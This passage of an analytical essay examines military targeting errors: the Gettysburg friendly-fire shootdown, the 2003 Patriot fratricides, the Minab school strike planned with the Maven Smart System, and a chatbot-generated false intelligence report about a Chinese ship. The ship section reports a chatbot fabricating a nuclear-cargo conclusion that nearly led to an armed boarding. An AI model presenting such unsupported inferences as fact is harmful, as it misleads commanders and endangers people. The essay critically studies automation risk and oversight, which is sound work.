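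If the same figures hold for Link 16 and the odds start even, someone who thinks both systems are working multiplies 50 by 50 and is 99.96% sure that the silent contact is a missile. With both systems degraded, the correct odds are 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. If a single fault blocks both kinds of message, the second silence adds no evidence and the probability is only 67%.

The numbers are made up, but the investigators did cite "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. A shared fault is possible. Eyer writes that the software connecting IFF to the rest of Aegis arrived with defects nobody had told the crew about, and that it was delaying IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare reports. A Navy officer later told reporters, including TWZ, that a software fault affecting IFF had been found across the fleet, but didn't confirm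 the rest of Eyer's account.

Aegis also has a last safeguard. According to Eyer, the system automatically challenges a target before any missile launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. But the safeguard and the friendly label on the screen are not independent checks, because both rely on IFF and a single fault can disable both.

Eyer says that with the group under attack, its ships had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". That rule made missing replies even more dangerous, because a broken IFF set would make friendly aircraft targets.

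### Why the team couldn't put the captain right

Situational awareness means knowing what is around you, what it is doing and what will probably happen next. The investigators concluded that the captain had little of it and that the team in the combat information center couldn't help him regain it.

Some of the trouble began before takeoff. Nobody from the air wing could recall anyone representing the Gettysburg's air-defence role at the rehearsal for the strike. Shukla reports that the crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the distances at which the ship and the fighters would hand targets to each other. During the evening, commanders reassigned some strike jets to hunt drones and missiles. The captain, who had called up the chain of command at the time to object, told investigators the change was a surprise.

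The captain probably had the wrong list of aircraft in mind, and the team had no better one. Adding more people doesn't fix that if they all work from the same picture, as F-35 pilots in formation do. Someone had to bring in a fact from outside that picture, such as the state of the IFF equipment or the number of aircraft still flying.

The consoles may also have shown useful evidence. The first jet was doing 300 knots. Subsonic anti-ship missiles usually fly faster than that and much closer to the water, although neither its speed nor its altitude ruled out a missile. The Washington Times quotes the investigators as saying that "multiple data points" should have indicated friendly aircraft. Eyer writes that an operator also recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button rather than speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer.

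Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Navy calls the missing behaviour "forceful backup", meaning that a subordinate who sees a mistake keeps pointing it out until somebody responds.

### Blue tracks on another display

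The strike group's lawyer was one of those people. At 23:25 the lawyer noticed "blue tracks" on a contact that had been taken for a cruise missile. Blue is the usual colour for friendly forces on US military displays. Air Force Times calls this the group staff's first indication that something was seriously wrong. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

The correct identity was therefore on a screen somewhere in the strike group while the Gettysburg treated the jet as a missile. It isn't clear from the published accounts which display the lawyer was watching, where its data came from, or how long it had shown the contact in blue. If the contact turned blue only after the launch, the display could have helped protect only the second jet.

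The group had no reliable way to get that information to the person about to fire. It used "command by negation", in which a ship's captain acts on their own authority unless a superior says no. This saves time when missiles are coming in, but it means a superior's silence counts as permission. The captain can't tell whether a silent superior agrees, hasn't noticed anything, or is still trying to work out what two conflicting displays mean.

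The carrier's battle watch captain, the officer on duty who could have intervened, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within the first two minutes, so most of that delay endangered other aircraft, including the third Super Hornet. A faster order might still have helped the second jet, because "hold fire" in US usage also means stopping missiles already in flight if possible. Investigators thought the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot. Others called for a cease-fire, but according to TWZ the crew ignored or didn't hear them.

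Counting aircraft might have been the easiest way to catch the error. The carrier's crew knows how many aircraft have launched and landed, and that count doesn't depend on IFF, Link 16 or the cruiser's radar. An hour and a half passed between the last strike aircraft landing and the first shot. If the carrier's crew had read out the list of aircraft still flying, and somebody on the Gettysburg had written it down, the cruiser's crew would have known to expect tankers.

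The ship could also have asked the carrier about the contact as soon as it appeared. The first jet was already talking to the approach controllers, so somebody on the Truman knew who was on that line of approach. The Gettysburg did announce the engagement, but listeners then had to find the track on their own screens, see that it was friendly, and object in the seconds before launch. Asking the carrier whether the contact was one of its aircraft would have put that burden on the ship that wanted to fire, and at 23:23 there was about a minute to ask.

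Software could speed up the comparison by sounding an alarm whenever two units give the same object different identities. The alarm would need a working data link, and during an outage it would stay silent even if their identifications conflicted, so it has to show "no connection" differently from "no conflict". It also has to match the two units' tracks correctly, which is hard when the network is already producing bad tracks.

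A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres during a 30-second check, so if the contact had been a real missile, the ship might have lost its best chance to shoot. A second display can also be wrong, and if a blue symbol on it automatically cancelled an engagement, one mislabelled missile could sink a ship. It makes more sense to treat a disagreement as a reason to ask a person by voice, provided the target is far enough away. The second display also has to get its data by a different route, because the IFF problem ran across the fleet and another Aegis ship might have shown the same wrong picture.

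### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

American air defences had made a similar mistake two decades earlier. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and fired to protect itself. According to the US inquiry, the aircraft's IFF was probably not working. The British inquiry, as Shukla summarizes it, also faulted Patriot's criteria for recognizing such missiles, its rules of engagement and the crew's training. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace, and a deliberate pause could have allowed time to classify the jet correctly.

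On 2 April another Patriot engagement killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that air-defence units shared much less information than people assumed. It called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

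Patriot and Aegis are an older kind of automated system, built on tracking algorithms and rules that engineers wrote in advance, not on language models. Patriot classified the Tornado and White's F/A-18 as missiles, whereas the Gettysburg's screens showed the Super Hornets only as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for missiles. All three crews had little time and a poor connection to other units. Better technology hasn't ended friendly fire. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports that another American aircraft brought down an F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026, which the military attributed to "incorrect targeting".

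### Bad judgment or a bad picture?

The Navy's investigators mostly blamed the Gettysburg's captain. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given the "totality of information" available. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology.

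This view has good support. More than 30 American surface warships had fought in the area, and the IFF fault wasn't confined to the Gettysburg, yet none of the other ships shot down a Super Hornet. At least some of the crew also knew that IFF kept failing. Standing orders required working IFF on every ship, but nobody reported the last five failures to the strike group, which would not have required a new display.

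But one shootdown is a poor measure of how often the picture was wrong. Other crews may have had the same faults on quieter nights or when no friendly jet was in the wrong place. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake, and the missiles failed to reach it only because of a radar malfunction. The Navy may learn as much about the risk from a near miss like that as from a lost aircraft.

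The finding against the captain also depends on what counts as "available" information. The approach controllers knew about the first jet, the lawyer saw blue tracks, the previous shift knew about the IFF trouble, and the Truman knew which aircraft were still airborne. An investigator can take months to gather these facts, but the captain had about a minute, and they were spread across two ships and several radio circuits. It's fair to blame the captain for not asking, but less fair to judge the decision as if the answers had been on the screen.

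The faulty picture seems to explain the first missile better than training and command do. The contact had appeared only about a minute earlier, and the missing replies looked like evidence of a threat. Training and command matter more for what followed, since by then people elsewhere in the group had seen the mistake or were shouting about it, but no order came. The two explanations overlap, though, because better training might have led someone to query the first track, and the second shot came only 40 seconds after the first.

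The Navy has acted on both explanations. Officials told TWZ that it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Whether the training helps will depend on what it teaches. Shukla quotes an American Patriot platoon leader who complained that exercises included so many simultaneous threats that "all it trains you to do is just react". Crews drilled that way may get very good at quickly shooting whatever the display marks as hostile. To practise doubting the display, they need exercises in which IFF fails without warning and some of the contacts that don't respond are friendly.

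## The Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was on the target list for the opening strikes, even though the Americans who prepared them had much longer to check their targets than the Gettysburg's crew, who had about a minute to find out whose aircraft they were looking at.

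People soon suspected AI because the military had planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one map. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most public knowledge of the findings comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of it is secondhand, from one news outlet citing another.

### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which makes software for combining data, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the Maven programme, which includes image-recognition models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which people see and use the results. It reports that the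 platform has roughly 80,000 users.

Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024, and the number has grown since. Maven's data can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The F-35, by comparison, fuses five sensor systems and two data links.

Image-recognition models search the video and pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. A person then reviews the label. After selecting a target, the user can compare the distance, fuel and time to strike of aircraft or other weapons available nearby, and an algorithm can propose and rank the options. The user can order the attack and watch the result in the same program.

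Large language models came later. According to CSIS, they let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, work with uploaded documents, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions when the war began. An official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain.

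Commanders like the platform because it saves labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one with more than 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

These figures measure only speed and staffing, though. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support that. A cell that handles the same number of targets with a hundredth of the staff may be just as accurate, or it may miss more mistakes because the people who used to notice them are gone.

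Maven gives its users more access to evidence than the cruiser's crew or an F-35 pilot had. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a Pentagon demonstration in which the user can select and deselect types of data on a single display, rather like the F-35's single-sensor view. A user who agrees that a yellow box contains a truck has checked the image model's work, but agreeing that a box contains a building doesn't verify who uses it. For a fixed site, that information usually comes from a database entry that another person wrote years earlier.

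### One target every 86 seconds

In the first 24 hours of the war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a total of 13,000 targets after one month, or about 430 a day, one every 200 seconds.

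The figure of 86 seconds per target measures how quickly the strikes happened, not how long somebody had to review each target. Much of the checking came earlier. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target. Planners choose such targets in advance from a list that the US has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would normally check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

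Reviewers also work in parallel, so the average time available per target depends on how many reviewers there are. If 20 people each spent 12 hours rechecking 1,000 targets, they would average a little over 14 minutes per target, while 100 people would average 72 minutes. Without the real staffing figures, we can't infer from the pace of the strikes how long anyone looked at the school.

Fourteen minutes is enough to compare an old satellite image with a newer one already on file, but probably not to order a new image or search Persian-language sources for every building in a compound. The pace matters more as a war goes on, because planners use up the prepared list and start adding targets they have just found. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

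### How a school stayed on the list

The mistake dated from the school's separation from a Revolutionary Guard base, about ten years before the strike. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. NPR's own review of the imagery, carried by Michigan Public (2026), also dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016.

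By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of American reporting on the inquiry.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but this made no difference. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the analyst used a digital tool with no link to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops its targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

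Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, and nobody corrected the entry. The school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", according to a letter to the defense secretary published by the Office of Senator Kaine. Each new approval may have made the entry look more reliable. But if every reviewer relied on the same old label and picture, the later approvals added little evidence beyond the first.

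The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database, then passed the site to CENTCOM. The "target coding" still marked the school building as military, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the separate entrance and the football pitch were already there, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Either the reviewers didn't recognize the school in the picture, or they relied on the label without studying the picture, or the reported age is wrong.

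In July 2026, CNN reported that there had been warnings about out-of-date intelligence before the strike. Two of its sources said senior commanders ignored them out of "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists at the start of the war, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (2026). The New Arab adds that analysts couldn't update all the information before the attack. How much the warnings could have helped depends on what they contained. A warning that many entries were old wouldn't have identified which of 1,000 targets was a school, but it would have been a good reason to postpone those with the oldest pictures.

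Bloomberg reported a fuller account of the inquiry in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI among the factors the inquiry identified. According to 凤凰网's summary of the findings, some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

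CENTCOM received the investigators' findings in April, according to the television station KEYT, but an official said it needed more time because the failures went back years. Members of Congress called for the findings' release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg story by the partisan site Crust News. No public version appears to have followed.

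Accounts of the attack disagree on the number of dead and the number of missiles. Crust News cites the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while KEYT cites Iranian state media as saying 168 children and 14 adults died. Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children died. Just Security, a legal journal, describes three missiles, but most later accounts mention two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found in July that there was still no complete list of the dead, and blamed both the Pentagon's silence and Iran's politicization of the attack.

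### Hidden, unread or never entered

Someone in the US government knew in 2019 that the building had changed, but the people who approved the 2026 strike apparently did not. This could have happened in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's interface hid the evidence | The platform held a newer image, the date of the old one or the 2019 note, but users couldn't easily see it | No public account describes what the Minab entry looked like on screen |
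| The evidence was available but unread | People could have opened newer images or public sources, or had warnings in hand, and went ahead without checking | Commercial images and Iranian business listings showed a school, and CNN's sources describe ignored warnings |
| The evidence never entered the system | Careful reviewers would keep approving the site as long as they looked only inside the system | The analyst's note sat in an unlinked tool, and reviewers approved the site repeatedly |

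The evidence for the unlinked note is the strongest, because the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg both describe it. The note also fits the repeated approvals. A better display would not have helped, because Maven can't show a note that none of its data sources contains. The remedy is to connect the databases or give reviewers a way to reach the evidence without going through the target database.

Yet the note can't explain everything, because information about the school was public. Albergotti writes that a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster and that, according to Reuters, the school appeared in Iranian business listings. A UN fact-finding mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime. The State Department didn't consider the mission's report credible. A reviewer with a web browser had an independent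 way to check the target.

US targeting doctrine includes target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but The Decoder reports that this step is optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

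The usual way of requesting help may also have hindered reviewers. Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer who notices something odd about a target can send it to computer-vision software, which compares satellite images in detail to find changes. Such software is most useful for finding changes that people miss, but under this practice it examines only sites where a person has already noticed something. It would have examined the school only if someone had begun to doubt the entry.

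There is less support for the idea that the interface hid the evidence, but some staff expected Maven to warn them, which raises a closely related problem. On the Gettysburg, operators who didn't know that IFF was failing took a missing reply as a sign of a threat. People at CENTCOM may have made a similar mistake if they thought Maven checked for stale data and took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety.

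Suppose 10 out of 1,000 targets have dangerously outdated entries. If the software catches nine of them, one gets through without a warning, and if it doesn't check for outdated entries, all ten do. Either way, a user who opens one of the missed entries sees a target with no warning. The absence of a warning is reassuring only to someone who knows what the software checks and how often it succeeds.

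Palantir's reply is partly fair. The DIA wrote the entry, and a software company can't be expected to know what has happened to a building in Minab. But software can show an image's age even if no one has checked whether the image is still accurate. A provenance line on the target's page, such as "image from 2019, label older", could have helped a reviewer short of time decide which targets to examine first. Maven may already show something like this. If it does, reviewers also failed to read that line, and the case for blaming the interface is even weaker.

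On present evidence, the best explanation is that one analyst's discovery went no further because the note was not linked, and that it was not repeated because nobody read the public sources. Maven's logs could change this explanation, since they might show which images the reviewers opened and what information appeared beside them.

### People or AI?

Several early accounts said AI was not to blame. Albergotti's sources attributed the deaths to the people who collect intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably reflected a common but sometimes devastating human error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target.

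The Decoder, however, repeats a claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This is hard to reconcile with the description of Minab as a fixed site on a list that long predated the war. Claude may have summarized documents about such targets or helped rank them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven as a whole identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. That is a broader role than Albergotti describes, but it doesn't imply that a language model was the source of the Minab entry.

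The people who blame humans are almost certainly right about where the error came from. A person or a manual process had labelled the site as military, and the label was wrong by about 2016, before Project Maven began in 2017. The September findings address why nobody caught the error in 2026. Overreliance on AI is also a human failing, so blaming humans is consistent with saying they relied too much on Maven.

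It's still uncertain how much the overreliance mattered. If CENTCOM staff dropped a check because they believed Maven was doing it, the platform contributed to the deaths without displaying anything false. If they would have skipped the check anyway, for lack of time or staff, Maven made little difference. Reviewers had been approving the site for years, which suggests that the old methods also missed the mistake.

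Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also warned Albergotti against "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review".

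Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more imagery and public information than people can. That's plausible, since current image models can easily recognize a football pitch or a new wall. But nobody seems to have used a model to check the imagery, and a model given only the DIA's label would have repeated the error.

Some targeting experts propose automatically checking each target against public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder. If the check flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each could spend almost five hours on each of the 50 flagged sites. The check would miss places that public maps don't show, and an enemy could add a false school to a map to protect a headquarters. Still, it would add outside evidence, unlike a second review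 of the same database.

### Early Maven in Syria and Somalia

One wrongly labelled school can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. Shabibi (2026) looked for an answer in the programme's early years in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis that the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. It begins with the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

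A man named Barakat later told NPR that he was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account. If it is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but couldn't determine who was inside, and a person who confirmed the detection wouldn't have learned that either.

For a broader comparison, Shabibi looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Airwars compared its records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the others.

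| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 correspond to the higher number of deaths per strike.

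Chance alone could easily explain the change in how often strikes harmed civilians. The two rates differ by six or seven percentage points, and both come from few strikes. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

The Intercept (2020) reported that the rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", removing a requirement of near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could then approve strikes. Nine months of the "before" period fall after this change, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones, let alone the effect of the rules from that of the software.

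The records are difficult to work with. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, and that it has become harder to tell which country carried out a strike. Its archived page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The two minimums in Shabibi's comparison total 104 for just four years, so the new analysis presumably includes alleged strikes that the older estimate leaves out. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, objects that Airwars sometimes attributes strikes to the United States based on vague references to international partners.

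The Pentagon doesn't disclose which strikes used Maven, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. With that information, researchers could compare strikes with and without the software in the same months and under the same rules. Shabibi acknowledges that without it, establishing AI's part in the harm is close to impossible. The analysis claims only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support that.

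Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures don't disprove this, since deaths might have risen even more without Maven. They also concern an early version of Maven. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. But Bot Mutiny notes that these accuracy figures don't refer specifically to Somalia, whose drone footage was the models' first training material.

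### The approval button

In September 2026, witnesses discussed military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. In Ukraine, AI had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes.

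The Minab strike shows that time alone isn't enough for reviewers to verify a target, because the people who approved this one may have had days, and there had been years to correct the record. Information matters at least as much. Pentagon policy requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but reviewers can judge a building only by the latest information they have about it.

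Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that policymakers should consider how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is. He warned that a small change in the input can greatly change the output of a statistical AI system, and that it may be hard to reconstruct how a complex one reached a recommendation.

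The decision to strike the school should be easier to reconstruct, because it rested on a database entry and a satellite picture. An auditor would need to know which image the reviewers had, whether its date was on the screen, how long they looked at it, and whether any of them opened a newer one.

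## A false AI-assisted intelligence report on a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the same war with Iran, an American intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from an AI chatbot. US forces were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered the mistake. The error about the Minab school had been in a database for about ten years, whereas this one was new and apparently went from a chatbot's answer to a military operation before anyone checked it properly.

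Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on four unnamed people familiar with it. Other outlets repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it.

### What happened, and who stopped it

An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst also had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report, and the report then circulated within the military.

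Commanders believed the report. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of them and a third source said military planes were in the air.

"Officials" whom CNN didn't identify caught the error. According to the passage that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, they "dug deeper" into the report only just before the planned operation and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

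Learning that a chatbot helped write a report is a reason to doubt it, but doesn't show that it is false. To show that this report was false, the officials had to compare its claim with other evidence, such as the manifest or the intercepts. Schuler writes that they took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, which suggests that they made such a comparison, but the accounts don't identify which document disproved the claim.

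It also isn't clear why they looked at the evidence. If the military routinely reviews it before any boarding, it had a working safeguard, although a late one. But the next false report may get through if this one was caught only because an officer happened to find it odd. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence community, but they gave no count that would help show which explanation is right.

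CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread an ambiguous item or made up the cargo. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that nobody has identified the chatbot or established whether it was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN, and Central Command didn't immediately respond to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

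One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is more cautious, predicting that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

### From the manifest to the commander

A ship's manifest records what the shipper declared, often in general terms, and many goods have both civilian and military uses. A vacuum pump, for example, might go to a uranium enrichment plant or a food factory. Even when the manifest is accurate, the claim that a ship is carrying nuclear weapons components is therefore usually an inference about the cargo.

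The analyst was probably the last person before the final review who had access to both the manifest data and the chatbot's answer, and comparing them might have taken a few minutes. But the answer drew on two kinds of intelligence, which can seem to confirm each other even when they don't both contain information about the cargo. For example, if public records identified the ship's owner and an intercept mentioned the ship's name, combining them would give a fuller account of the ship but no evidence about its cargo.

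The value of the chatbot's answer also depended on why the analyst asked. Suppose a chatbot recognizes 99% of ships with nuclear components and wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. If one ship in 10,000 carries such components, only about 9% of its alarms are correct. If other evidence had already raised the chance that this ship carried them to one in 100, an alarm would have about a 91% chance of being correct. A reader who sees only the alarm can't tell which case applies, and the analyst's reason for being interested in this ship isn't public.

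The next readers had the finished report, and Schuler writes that its familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. It was understandable to be influenced by this, because polish used to be some evidence of care. Before chatbots, someone who wrote a polished report had normally spent hours with the material.

Suppose 95% of careful analyses used to result in a well-organized report, compared with 20% of careless ones. Good organization was then evidence of care, because careful analyses were almost five times as likely to produce it. If AI formatting raises the figure for careless analyses to 95% too, good organization no longer helps readers tell the two apart. Readers who learned to trust well-organized reports under the old conditions will still trust them.

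By the time the claim reached commanders, other people were acting on it. An officer who joined the planning late would have found a formal report, a boarding team and aircraft overhead. The officer may have taken these as signs that somebody had confirmed the cargo, when they all followed from one chatbot answer.

Boarding a ship is one way to verify its cargo, and navies do it partly because shipping papers can be false. Commanders could reasonably act without being certain if the alternative was letting nuclear components reach their destination. But this boarding involved armed people on a Chinese ship in the middle of a war. Reading the manifest first, or looking for port records and photographs of the loading, would have been much less risky, and commanders could then have boarded only if the claim passed those checks.

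### What the sourcing rules require

American intelligence agencies already have rules meant to expose weak evidence. Congress demanded them in 2004, after the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks and the false reports of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The main ones are two directives from the Director of National Intelligence, in versions issued in 2015. These directives cover the agencies' analytic products, but it isn't clear whether the ship report counted as one.

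Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must also explain their uncertainty, distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires them to cite the source of reported information so that readers can find the original, and to describe what affects the source's reliability, such as its age, its access to the facts or a possible motive to deceive. The directives also encourage a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

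Directive 203 separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, and the directive assigns ranges to words such as "likely" (55% to 80%) and "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Confidence reflects how good the basis for the judgment is. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In the example of the aircraft that is 67% likely to be hostile, "likely" is the right word whether the sensors conflict or provide hardly any evidence. The analyst can explain which it is in a statement of confidence.

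A language model can imitate all of this because the rules describe features of a text, and models are good at producing text with specified features.

| Requirement | What an AI-written report can easily supply | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source citations | A reference after every statement | Support for the statement in the cited document |
| Source descriptions | A fluent sentence on each source's reliability | Knowledge of the source's record or motives |
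| Likelihood and confidence | "Likely" and "moderate confidence" in the approved places | Anyone's actual weighing of the evidence |
| Information kept apart from judgment | Separate paragraphs, with "we assess" in the second | Correct sorting of what goes in each |
| Alternative explanations | A paragraph on innocent uses of the cargo | Any attempt to find out which use is real |

Confidence levels are probably the easiest to fake, because a reader can't open a document to check whether "moderate" was right. A model may have a useful measure of its own uncertainty, but the stated confidence level needn't reflect it. Citations are the hardest to fake if somebody opens them, but that takes time and the right clearance, and many recipients of a report based on signals intelligence may not be allowed to see the intercepts.

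The rule about separating information from judgment could have been especially useful here. "The manifest lists nuclear weapons components" sounds like a fact, whereas "The manifest lists vacuum pumps, and we assess that they are for nuclear weapons" shows readers where the conclusion begins and lets them ask why the pumps couldn't be for something else. If a chatbot draws that conclusion and the analyst reports it as information, the report breaks the rule even if it is formatted correctly.

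Directive 203's requirement to describe methods should also cover the use of a chatbot. The officials had to investigate to learn that AI was involved, so the report presumably didn't say so prominently. A plain disclosure would have helped, but if analysts use AI for nearly everything, "prepared with AI assistance" will appear on every report and won't help anyone choose which to check. It would be more useful to state which conclusions came from a model and whether a person had confirmed them in the original documents.

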